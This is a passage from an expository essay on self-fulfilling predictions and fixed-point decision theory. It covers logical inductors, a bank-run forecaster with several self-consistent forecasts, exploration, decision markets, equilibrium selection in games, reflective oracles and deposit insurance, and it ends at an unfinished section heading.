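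Demski's picture of learning borrows from logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. The algorithm works like a stock market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are efficient computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

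To do this, the algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain. It takes a list of trial prices and raises each one by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Trades have to vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit whatever turns out to be true.

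The same method also handles statements about the prices themselves. One example is a series of daily statements that each read "today this statement costs less than 80 cents". A trader who has noticed the pattern buys when the price is below 80 cents and sells when it is above. The prices therefore converge on 80 cents, so closely that no trader can tell which side the next one will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80 per cent confident of this very claim.

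Only one price is possible for those statements, because they become false when people are too confident of them, but several may be possible when confidence makes a statement true. *Logical inductors in multistable situations* is a posted question about which price the algorithm would choose in that case. The reply was that the criterion doesn't require any particular one. The published algorithm ends up near one of the fixed points, but which one depends on the weights it gives to different programs. None of the consistent prices offers traders a sure profit, so ruling out exploitable prices doesn't narrow the choice.

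### Why stable beliefs are easier to learn

Suppose traders in such a market buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if there is a bank run, and depositors react to the share price as they do to the predictor.

| Price of a share | Average payment | Who profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.237 | Sellers |
| 0.55 | 0.542 | Sellers |
| 0.65 | 0.658 | Buyers |
| 0.95 | 0.963 | Buyers |

Traders who sell at 0.25 make money by pushing the price down towards 0.2, so they can push harder the next time. Traders who push the price from 0.95 towards 1 do equally well. But a trader who believes in the unstable fixed point at 0.6 sells at 0.65 and buys at 0.55, and loses money on both trades. This is why Demski thinks an agent can learn stable fixed points but probably not unstable ones.

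In the comments on Demski's essay, readers discussed a trader who knows the unstable point exactly and is rich enough to hold the price there. Demski replied that this trader would only break even, since shares that cost 60 cents would pay 60 cents on average. Its wealth would go up and down at random until it eventually went broke.

Stability has nothing to do with how good a fixed point is. Demski warns that stable fixed points may be terrible and unstable ones wonderful. Stability also helps only if the agent's probability is already close to the fixed point. The bank's fixed point at 0.2 is stable, but an agent that gives h a weight of 10 per cent announces 1 every time and never gets near 0.2.

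Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, was more optimistic and sketched how an agent could learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches, A and B, each of which can be up or down. It believes that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. The switch it controls responds to its expectations. If it gives "up" a probability of x, that switch is up with probability

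m(x) = ½ + ½ × ∛(2x − 1).

This function has stable fixed points at 0 and 1 and an unstable one at 1/2. At first the agent gives equal weight to controlling A and to controlling B, so its probability x for either switch must satisfy x = ½m(x) + ¼. The solutions are about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. Suppose the agent adopts 0.68 for both switches and actually controls A. A is then up about 85 per cent of the time and B about half the time, so evidence accumulates that the agent controls A. As that hypothesis gains weight, the fixed point for B moves back to 1/2 and the one for A moves towards 1, where the agent always puts A up.

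If the agent had started at the unstable 0.5, both switches would have behaved like fair coins and the agent would have learned nothing. If the switch instead followed ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, which makes 0 and 1 unstable, the undecided agent's only fixed point would be 0.5, and it would have nothing to choose. Kosoy concluded that agents can learn to use stable fixed points, and saw no problem with limiting them to those.

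The sketch is persuasive for motors and switches, but that case is favourable. The agent considers only two hypotheses, it controls something under both, and they make different predictions at the belief it starts with. Demski's false hypothesis causes harm because its predictions are correct at the only belief the agent is willing to hold.

### Trying out other beliefs

Another commenter doubted that the problem was serious. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would create utopia, you could find out by trying it, but you never would because you would see no reason to try. Nobody considers this a defect in your reasoning. Demski accepted the comparison and suggested that such difficulties may just be part of life. They count against FixDT only in that a theory without them would be nicer.

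The handstand comparison fits beliefs that an agent has no reason to expect much from, but it fits the bank badly. Nobody gives the handstand a 90 per cent chance of working, whereas the agent that keeps announcing that a run is certain gives 90 per cent of its weight to a hypothesis on which announcing 0.2 would be accurate and worth 80, and the epistemic constraint stops it from trying that announcement.

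Demski made this point about exploration in general, arguing that an agent that announces only fixed points of its own map can never confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in. The commenter answered that the agent can still learn indirectly, because what it observes at one belief changes its map elsewhere. If the map moves probabilities outwards all along the edge of some region, there must be an unstable fixed point inside. The agent can try its estimate of that point, see which way the true map moves the probabilities, and correct the estimate. If the agent adopts a true fixed point, any hypothesis under which it isn't a fixed point makes a wrong prediction there and loses weight.

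At the bank, the agent estimates that announcing 0.2 would lead to a run with probability 0.24, so the necessary experiment would require it to misstate its belief by only four percentage points. Ten such announcements would be followed by about two runs if g is right and about six if h is right, so the agent would soon know which hypothesis to drop. If g is right, it could then announce 0.2 honestly. A small, temporary breach of the epistemic constraint can therefore be enough to escape the trap, but FixDT as Demski states it doesn't allow one.

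### Untested options

The same weakness appears in agents that choose ordinary actions, such as the program in the five-and-ten problem, which always takes five dollars instead of ten. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can go wrong too. The expected value of taking the ten depends on the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it. If the agent is certain it won't take the ten, Demski and Garrabrant note, those probabilities are zero divided by zero, and the agent can assign them any value.

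Adding a little uncertainty doesn't fix this. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would then be insane, so it goes left. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists an agent's inability to observe untaken actions as one of the two. In his version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent has a logical inductor's probabilities but still isn't guaranteed to learn to take the ten.

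The standard remedy is to make the agent occasionally take every action at random. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to experiment, or it could treat experiments as a special case and ignore what they show. Even then, an action can have different results when it is an experiment than when it is a habit. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but an agent whose policy is to steal doesn't get the job. Similarly, if a predictor usually announces 1, depositors could dismiss a rare 0.2 as a glitch.

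In decision markets, people can deliberately exploit a version of this problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes such a market as a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule that turns their forecasts into a decision. Suppose a city uses one to choose between two bridges, and traders estimate that the northern bridge would be worth 80 and the southern one 60. A rich trader who wants the southern bridge bets heavily against the northern one and pushes its forecast down to 50. The city builds the southern bridge, cancels all bets about the northern one and refunds the money. Changing the decision costs the trader nothing, and because the northern bridge is never built, nobody can show that the forecast of 50 was wrong.

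Demski compares the false hypothesis in FixDT to this trader because both avoid a test by ruling out an option. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a scoring failure. If the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action, the advice determines which forecasts anyone can check. No scoring rule that treats the options alike reliably rewards honest forecasts if the decision-maker always picks the top-rated option.

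Randomness helps here too. If every action has some chance of being chosen, a suitable scoring rule gives forecasters the same expected payment as separate markets in which every forecast counts. The city could give the top-rated bridge a very high probability and the other a very low one. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by decision markets, suggests that the government instead randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise accept. Occasionally dropping a good policy does less harm than adopting a bad one. The random rejections yield reliable estimates of what happens without a policy, but the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

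*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a remedy that doesn't rely on randomness. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and consults many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

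Suppose this agent always takes the five dollars, which count as a reward of 0.5, and a hypothesis recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1. The agent has to test the hypothesis, and every test yields the promised reward. The agent therefore cannot reject the hypothesis indefinitely and must eventually raise its own estimate to 1. Since it is not allowed to overestimate its rewards, it then has to take the ten almost every time.

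Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision by promising rewards. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays what it promised and receives what the option yields. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each receives a small allowance in every round, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average amount paid out per round approaches zero. A hypothesis that steers the agent away from the ten dollars has to outbid the one that recommends them, so it pays about 1 for an option that yields 0.5.

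They object to requiring randomness because it can serve the wrong aim. In one of their examples, an option pays 0.5 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the certain option misses a payment of 1 every time, but no predictable choice could have collected it. In their theory, they judge the agent by the rewards it actually gets, and by that standard it does as well as a predictable agent can.

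Demski calls this approach perhaps the best remedy for untested options but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT. The bank example suggests why that would be difficult. A hypothesis that recommends announcing 0.2 and promises 80 would pass its tests, but so would one that recommends announcing 0 and promises 88, even though a run would then follow 12 per cent of the time. An agent that judged hypotheses only by their rewards would therefore learn to misreport. To prevent this, the tests would also have to compare each announcement with the frequency of runs, and the agent would still have to be allowed to make announcements that it doesn't yet believe.

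### Tilting beliefs towards success

Another way to help an agent find good fixed points is to bias its beliefs in their favour. The idea comes from active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an organism moves by predicting its own movements and then making the predictions come true. The organism has no separate utility function, and its goals are outcomes to which it gives artificially high probabilities. A thirsty person strongly expects to have a drink soon, and the easiest way to make this expectation accurate is to get one. In FixDT, motors also follow expectations, but the expectations are not biased towards good outcomes.

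Demski considers adding the optimism to the motors. If a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability that the robot expects, every probability is a fixed point and none is stable, so the robot has nothing to learn from. The motor could instead shift that probability towards the better outcome. Suppose turning on is better, and the motor turns on with probability (p + 1)/2, where p is the probability the robot expects. A robot that expects 0.2 then finds that the motor turns on 60 per cent of the time. If it revises its expectation to 0.6, the figure becomes 80 per cent, and so on towards 1, which is the only fixed point and is stable. The false hypothesis about the bank used the same formula, but here the formula is true and leads the robot to the better outcome.

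The robot never learns to leave its motor half on, but Demski accepts this because the robot needs to learn only the actions it would want to choose. The objection is that the motor needs information about which outcomes are better. The more the motor corrects the robot's expectations, the more of the decision it makes. A designer might as well give the motor access to the robot's beliefs and have it pick the best action, which is the classical design with separate modules for beliefs and goals.

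The other version puts the bias into the forecasts themselves. Reporters at the news network that covers weak banks have noticed that there are always about 5 per cent more runs than they forecast. They honestly raise their numbers to match, which causes still more runs. At this rate, a forecast of 100 runs in one week grows to about 163 ten weeks later, so the executives order the 10 per cent cut. The forecasts then shrink by 5.5 per cent a week, from 100 to about 57 after ten weeks, though there are still 5 per cent more runs than forecast.

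At the bank, the same cut removes both the tipping point at 0.6 and the certain run at 1. The predictor announces 90 per cent of the last observed probability each day, and its announcements settle at about 0.154 from any starting point. The true probability of a run is then about 0.172, and the deposits are worth about 83, slightly more than under the best honest forecast. This method doesn't require knowledge of the reaction function or a search for its fixed points.

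Demski's objections to misreporting also apply here. Depositors who learn of the cut will divide each announcement by 0.9, which will restore all three original fixed points. The method is therefore safest when whatever receives the announcement cannot learn, as with a simple motor.

### Drives that move only what is free

In the essay *Agents as webs of beliefs*, Richard Ngo tries to keep the optimism of active inference without the false beliefs. Ngo pictures an agent's beliefs as a web in which each belief has to fit its neighbours, though the web may never be fully consistent.

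Ngo's example is a runner with a race next month. She gives herself a 25 per cent chance of training for it, and whatever she expects about training will come true. Her chance of winning is 36 per cent if she trains and 4 per cent if she doesn't, which makes it 12 per cent overall. To represent winning as a goal, as in active inference, she fixes her probability of winning at a higher figure, say 28 per cent, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. This raises her probability of training to 75 per cent, which makes her more likely to train.

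But someone who wants to win should train. The 75 per cent comes only from the numbers she happened to start with. A higher target causes a worse problem, because if she fixes her chance of winning at 50 per cent, she can't reach it even by being certain to train, which gives her only a 36 per cent chance. She then has to overestimate how much training helps or underestimate her rivals, and these errors spread through the rest of her beliefs.

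Ngo proposes that goals should influence beliefs without fixing them. Goals exert upward pulls on beliefs, called drives, and evidence anchors them. A drive towards winning pulls on every belief connected with winning. The runner's estimate of how much training helps hardly moves, because her past races anchor it. Her estimate of the probability that she will train has no anchor, since any value would prove accurate, so even a weak drive can raise it to 1. Her estimated chance of winning then rises to 36 per cent, which is accurate.

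Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit of this process as the drives shrink toward zero relative to the anchors, an idea credited to Davidad. In that limit, goals affect only the beliefs that the evidence leaves undetermined. When the drives are stronger than that, every belief is slightly wishful, and beliefs differ from goals only in degree.

The proposal suits the runner because her possible beliefs form a continuous range, and she can move along it while staying accurate. The bank has only three fixed points, and the forecasts between them are inaccurate. Suppose the predictor starts at 1, and a drive lowers its forecast by 0.01 each time it revises the forecast to match the last result. The announcement stops falling at about 0.964, where the depositors' reaction raises it as much as the drive lowers it. Only a drive of about 0.025 or more pulls it past the tipping point. The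 network's 10 per cent cut succeeded at the bank because it was far stronger than this. A vanishingly small drive can't replace FixDT's comparison of separate fixed points, because it would leave the predictor at 1.

A reader suggested that a web with many more beliefs than its decisions require might always have some room to move towards a better equilibrium. Ngo was partly persuaded but thought a larger web would also give an agent more ways to get trapped by its own beliefs.

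Byrnes's account of the brain separates the two functions. The system that forms expectations, which Byrnes thinks resembles a logical inductor, also predicts the person's own actions. The valence system uses reinforcement learning to seek expectations it rates as good. In the runner's case, the first system learns that either expectation about training would come true, and the second favours the expectation of training because it leads to a better chance of winning. Nothing distorts her estimate of how much training helps, so the drives don't have to be small. Byrnes likens directly changing what she expects to do to changing a habit, and changing the ratings to changing what she wants.

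Byrnes also expects the first system to learn for itself what it controls. If some mechanism reads a set of the system's internal variables and acts on them, the system will come to treat those variables as predictions of the resulting actions. This is plausible for a motor or a hand, which a person moves in many ways from infancy. But a system that rates expectations can choose only among those that the predictor offers. If the predictor gives the false hypothesis a weight of 10 per cent, the only expectation it offers about the bank is that a run is certain, and the rating system has no alternative, however badly it rates that expectation.

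## Agents that predict one another

The bank's reaction function sums up what all the depositors do after an announcement. But each depositor makes predictions too, deciding whether to withdraw by forecasting what the others will do, while they forecast what she will do. Several agents' predictions can then come true together, and often more than one set of predictions would come true if the agents held it.

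### Nash equilibrium as mutual prediction

The simplest example is the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives one hunter's payoffs.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If an agent assigns probability q to the other agent hunting stag, its expected payoff is 4q from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag only if q is above 3/4. If both agents are certain that the other will hunt stag, both hunt stag and both predictions are correct. The same is true for hare.

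A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose every player predicts the others' strategies and responds to that prediction as well as possible. The predictions all come true exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may randomise. His proof used a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that a correct public forecast exists.

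The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4. Both options then have an expected payoff of 3, so neither agent has a reason to change. Like the bank's fixed point at 0.6, this equilibrium is a tipping point. If each agent thinks the other is slightly more likely to hunt stag, stag becomes the better choice for both.

The agents' belief modules face the same problem as the bank's predictor, but they also have to pick the same equilibrium. If one agent expects both to hunt stag and the other expects both to hunt hare, the first hunts stag alone and gets nothing, and both predictions are false. Fixed-point decision theory would help here because both agents prefer the equilibrium worth 4. It helps less when their interests differ, as when two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts. If each adopts the belief that they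 will both be at the concert he prefers, they spend the evening apart and both beliefs are false.

### Three rules for selecting an equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a general theory of equilibrium selection in the 1980s, defined two of the best-known rules. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others, here the one where both players hunt stag. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game with two actions, that is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so risk dominance selects hare.

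Thomas Schelling's focal points depend on details that the payoffs leave out. People who have to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place or time tend to think of Grand Central Station at noon, because they expect the stranger to think of it too. The payoffs of the stag hunt contain no focal point, but precedent can provide one. If the hunters caught a stag together yesterday, that may be enough to make them expect stag today, though a precedent of hunting hare could just as easily make them expect hare.

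A small change to the game helps to show whether each rule is a claim about beliefs or a preference over outcomes. Suppose each hunter receives a bonus of 2 whenever the *other* hunts hare. Neither hunter can influence their own bonus, so each should still hunt stag only if q is above 3/4, and the equilibria stay the same. But hunting hare together now gives each hunter 5, while hunting stag together still gives 4. Payoff dominance therefore switches from stag to hare, as a preference over outcomes would, although neither hunter's reasons for acting have changed. It becomes a claim about beliefs only if we add the assumption that players expect each other to aim for the best equilibrium.

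The bonus doesn't affect risk dominance, which selects hare in both games. Risk dominance is closer to a claim about beliefs, namely that players start out roughly undecided about what the other will do. If they start out 80 per cent confident that the other will hunt stag, they hunt stag too. A focal point is purely a claim about what players will expect, which an experimenter can test by asking them.

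However, a rule's success doesn't show that it was the right one to adopt. If all players use payoff dominance and know this, each predicts the others correctly. The same is true if they all use risk dominance. Choosing a rule is therefore another choice among self-fulfilling predictions.

### Reflective oracles

Game theory usually assumes that players can predict each other. This is harder when the players are programs. If each program predicts the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem with an imaginary device that every program can query.

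A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be correct. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly one half.

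Any candidate oracle can be described by a table that lists its chance of answering yes to every possible question. The table determines how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. The oracle is reflective if the answers in its table are already correct. The correct answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability passes p, but at p itself any mixture of the two is allowed, which fills the gap. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore used an extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one reflective oracle exists.

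More than one oracle may be correct. If the paradoxical program is changed so that its output matches the oracle's answer, it confirms either prediction, as the woman in her chair does. An oracle that always answers yes makes the program output 1 every time, so the yes is correct. An oracle that always answers no is equally correct.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It first scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and then considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

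½ + ½ × (expected utility of the first action − expected utility of the second).

E's probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is and takes the first action if the answer is yes. In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 makes stag worth q and hare worth 0.75, so E's probability is ½ + ½(q − 0.75).

| Oracle's answer to each agent | Resulting q | E's probability | Average payoff to each agent |
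|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 0.625 | 4 |
| Yes three times in four | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Always no | 0 | 0.125 | 3 |

In all three rows, the oracle's answers are correct and the agents have the same programs and utilities. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective about their questions, and that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. The agents' utilities determine which equilibria exist, but not which of them the oracle selects.

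In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. They use it to study players who have to learn each other's strategies. To do so, each player must give at least some probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on the others' beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues use a shared reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

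In a repeated game with known payoffs, such players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If the game itself is unknown, Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for players who regularly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while. They also show that an ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though it can't compute how close it is. The theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and they assume that all players consult the same oracle. If one stag hunter had the oracle that always answers yes and the other had the oracle that always answers no, they would again make false predictions about each other.

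Even a lone forecaster can depend on the choice of oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, constructs a predictor that accounts for hypotheses built from its own forecasts, and shows that none of them can outperform it by more than a bounded amount. The proof takes one reflective oracle as given, so it gives no reason to choose one oracle over another.

### Agents that predict themselves as well

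The agents in *Reflective Oracles* evaluate each action as if the other player's choice would stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But suppose an agent assigns probability s to its opponent being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the opponent being unrelated. Cooperating then yields 1 more than defecting if the opponent is a copy, because the copy makes the same choice,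 and 1 less if the opponent is unrelated. An agent that cares only about the current round therefore cooperates if s is above one half.

In the example, the agents are copies but don't know it. They always make the same move, so s rises as they play repeatedly. How far it rises depends on the prior, since an unrelated opponent could also have made the same moves by chance. Suppose the agent believes that half of all unrelated opponents would defect forever against a defector. If s starts at 0.4, it climbs towards 0.57 during mutual defection, and once it passes one half, both agents cooperate for good. If s starts at 0.3, it climbs only towards 0.46, and they defect forever.

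Both outcomes fit the agents' predictions, and the agents have the same payoffs in each. The prior determines the outcome, as it did in Carr's account of the handstand. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high starting value on grounds of simplicity, because a world with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This is a reasonable argument about what to expect before seeing any evidence, and it doesn't appeal to what the agents want. But it helps only when agents are alike, and two stag hunters can't use their similarity to work out which equilibrium to expect.

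Meulemans and colleagues also construct an ideal predictor that can make predictions about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that at least one such predictor exists for each suitable prior, but it is an open question whether there is only one. Even a fully specified prior may therefore not determine which predictor an agent uses.

The agents in the example keep cooperating partly because each believes that if it defected, the other would defect too. Neither defects again, so they stop testing this belief. Economists call an action and a belief self-confirming if the action is best given the belief and everything the agent observes fits the belief. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how such a belief can be wrong. An urn contains 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. A woman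 who doesn't know this bets repeatedly on the colour of the next ball, and learns only whether she has won. If she always bets on green, she wins about 39 per cent of the time. That is more than a third, so she may conclude that green is the most common colour and never find out that black would win half the time.

This weakness becomes extreme when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, because the requirement that observations confirm an agent's beliefs then rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies can be an equilibrium in their sense in this setting if each agent believes that doing anything else would be catastrophic.

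Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated without end, cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but independent learners usually end up defecting. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed rules, without being told which kind it faced. The networks learned to cooperate. When they trained only against each other, or were told at the start of each game whom they were playing, they ended up defecting.

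Further experiments suggested an explanation. A network trained against varied opponents learns to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. This makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can make cooperation the network's best response and then take more than a fair share. When two such networks try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The rewards were the same in every version of the experiment, so whether the networks cooperated depended on the mix of training partners and on whether they had to work out whom they were facing.

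### A mediator whose advice comes true

A mediator can also coordinate the players' expectations. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and each player does best by following the recommendation if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works this way. A driver with a green light goes because she expects the drivers facing red to stop, and they stop because they expect her to go.

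In the stag hunt, if the mediator tells both hunters to hunt stag, each expects the other to do so and does best by complying. Each also does best by complying if the mediator tells both to hunt hare, or tosses a coin and gives both the same advice. The coin toss gives each hunter an average payoff of 3.5. But if the mediator tells one to hunt stag and the other to hunt hare, and both know this is the plan, the one told to hunt stag will refuse.

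Such a mediator is a predictor. Telling the hunters "you will both hunt stag" has the same effect as telling them "you should both hunt stag", because they comply only if they expect the statement to come true. The mediator doesn't need the power to punish anyone, but it can't get players to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player who considers defecting assumes that the other will still follow the mediator's advice. Meulemans and colleagues say this distinguishes a correlated equilibrium from their own agents, which may expect a similar player to change course with them.

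Requiring accuracy also doesn't determine what the mediator should advise. A mediator that always says "stag" and one that always says "hare" are both always right, because the hunters follow the advice. To choose between stag and hare, the mediator needs an objective, such as maximizing the hunters' total payoff. If its objective were to protect deer, it would recommend hare, and the hunters would comply just as readily.

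### How economists fill the gap

Economists have long had to deal with models in which people's preferences, their resources and the available technology leave several outcomes possible. The macroeconomist Roger Farmer argues that beliefs should count as a separate fundamental alongside these three. A model then includes a belief function, a rule that describes how people form expectations from what they have observed. If the stag hunters expect each other to repeat last year's choice, for example, last year's hunt determines this year's equilibrium. Economists can estimate people's belief function from data, but an engineer who builds an agent has to choose one for it.

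Farmer and Bouchaud (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model an economy in which the true probability of an event is the average of everyone's beliefs about it, so any belief that everyone shared would be correct. In the model, people revise their beliefs after each outcome, newcomers with random beliefs occasionally replace them, and the disagreement never ends.

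They can also bet on the event, but the market price doesn't reveal the true probability, because it weights each person's belief by wealth. Suppose nine people with one dollar each believe the probability is 0.2, and one person with eleven dollars believes it is 0.9. The true probability is the unweighted average of their beliefs, 0.27, while the market price implies 0.585. Farmer and Bouchaud find that bold bets make some people so rich that their beliefs dominate the price.

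Another response is to change the situation so that the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analysed deposit insurance this way in 1983. In a numerical version of their model, 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests the money in projects that return 2 if left to finish and 1 if stopped early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what remains among the others.

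If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out 32, and the remaining 68 grows to 136, or about 1.81 for each of the others, so they are right to wait. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Waiting is better only if a depositor expects fewer than about 56 per cent to withdraw early. Both a run and no run are therefore equilibria, even though the bank is sound.

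Deposit insurance guarantees that people who wait will get their money. If the guarantee is worth more than withdrawing early, a depositor who doesn't need the money should wait whatever she expects the others to do, which leaves only one equilibrium. Similarly, if someone guarantees a payoff of at least 3.5 to anyone who hunts stag, both players hunt stag, catch one, and never claim the guarantee. The belief modules then no longer select the outcome, but only because whoever designed the insurance had already decided which outcome was bad.

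Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, building on work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, showed that a little uncertainty can also leave only one equilibrium. Suppose the value of a hare varies from one hunt to the next instead of always being 3, and can be below 0 or above 4. Each hunter privately observes the value with a small random error. If both hunters knew the value exactly, hunting stag together and both hunting hare would each be an equilibrium whenever the value was between 0 and 4.

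With the errors, a hunter who observes a value above 4 hunts hare whatever the other does. One who observes slightly less than 4 reasons that the other is about as likely to have observed a higher value as a lower one, so the chance that the other hunts hare is about one half or more. Stag is then worth at most about 2, and this hunter also chooses hare. The same reasoning applies to slightly lower observations, and so on down to 2. Similar reasoning works upwards to 2 from hunters who observe a value below 0 and always hunt stag. Each hunter therefore hunts stag after observing less than 2 and hare after observing more. When a hare is worth 3, they almost always hunt hare.

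This is the equilibrium that risk dominance selects, and it gives each hunter 3 when they could have had 4. The uncertainty removes the choice between equilibria without improving the result, and it has to be private to do even that. Morris and Shin found that several equilibria can return if people share public information that is precise enough compared with what they know privately. A trusted predictor's announcement about the bank is public information of this kind, since every depositor hears it and knows that the others have heard it.

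## Designs that spare the prediction module the choice

Deposit insurance leaves only one equilibrium because it changes the depositors' situation. Engineers can instead change the question they ask the belief module. Even when several predictions about the bank would each come true if announced, other questions about it have only one right answer, and accuracy alone then determines what the module reports.

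### When only one announcement is correct

The textbook separation needs no special design if the prediction has no effect on the outcome, as with a weather forecast. A weak effect also leaves the module nothing to choose. The average slope of g between any two fixed points is 1, so if g is continuous and its slope is below 1 everywhere, it has exactly one fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem gives a similar result for forecasts of many numbers at once. If the results of any two forecasts are always closer together than the forecasts were, by at least some fixed proportion, then exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and repeatedly replacing the forecast with its result leads to it from any starting point.

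The bank narrowly fails this test because the slope of g peaks at 1.16. If the announcement fails to reach the depositors one time in five, and they then run with probability 0.5, the probability of a run becomes 0.8 × g(p) + 0.1. This has a slope of at most 0.93, and its only fixed point is about 0.405. A slope below 1 is sufficient for a single fixed point but not necessary. If the announcement fails to arrive only one time in twenty, and uninformed depositors run with probability 0.2, the slope still reaches 1.10, but 0.2 is the only fixed point.

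A unique fixed point is not necessarily a good one. At the fixed point of 0.405, the deposits are worth 59.5, and no honest announcement could improve on that. Uniqueness also helps only if the predictor aims for the fixed point, because a predictor that maximises its score may misreport even when there is only one.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

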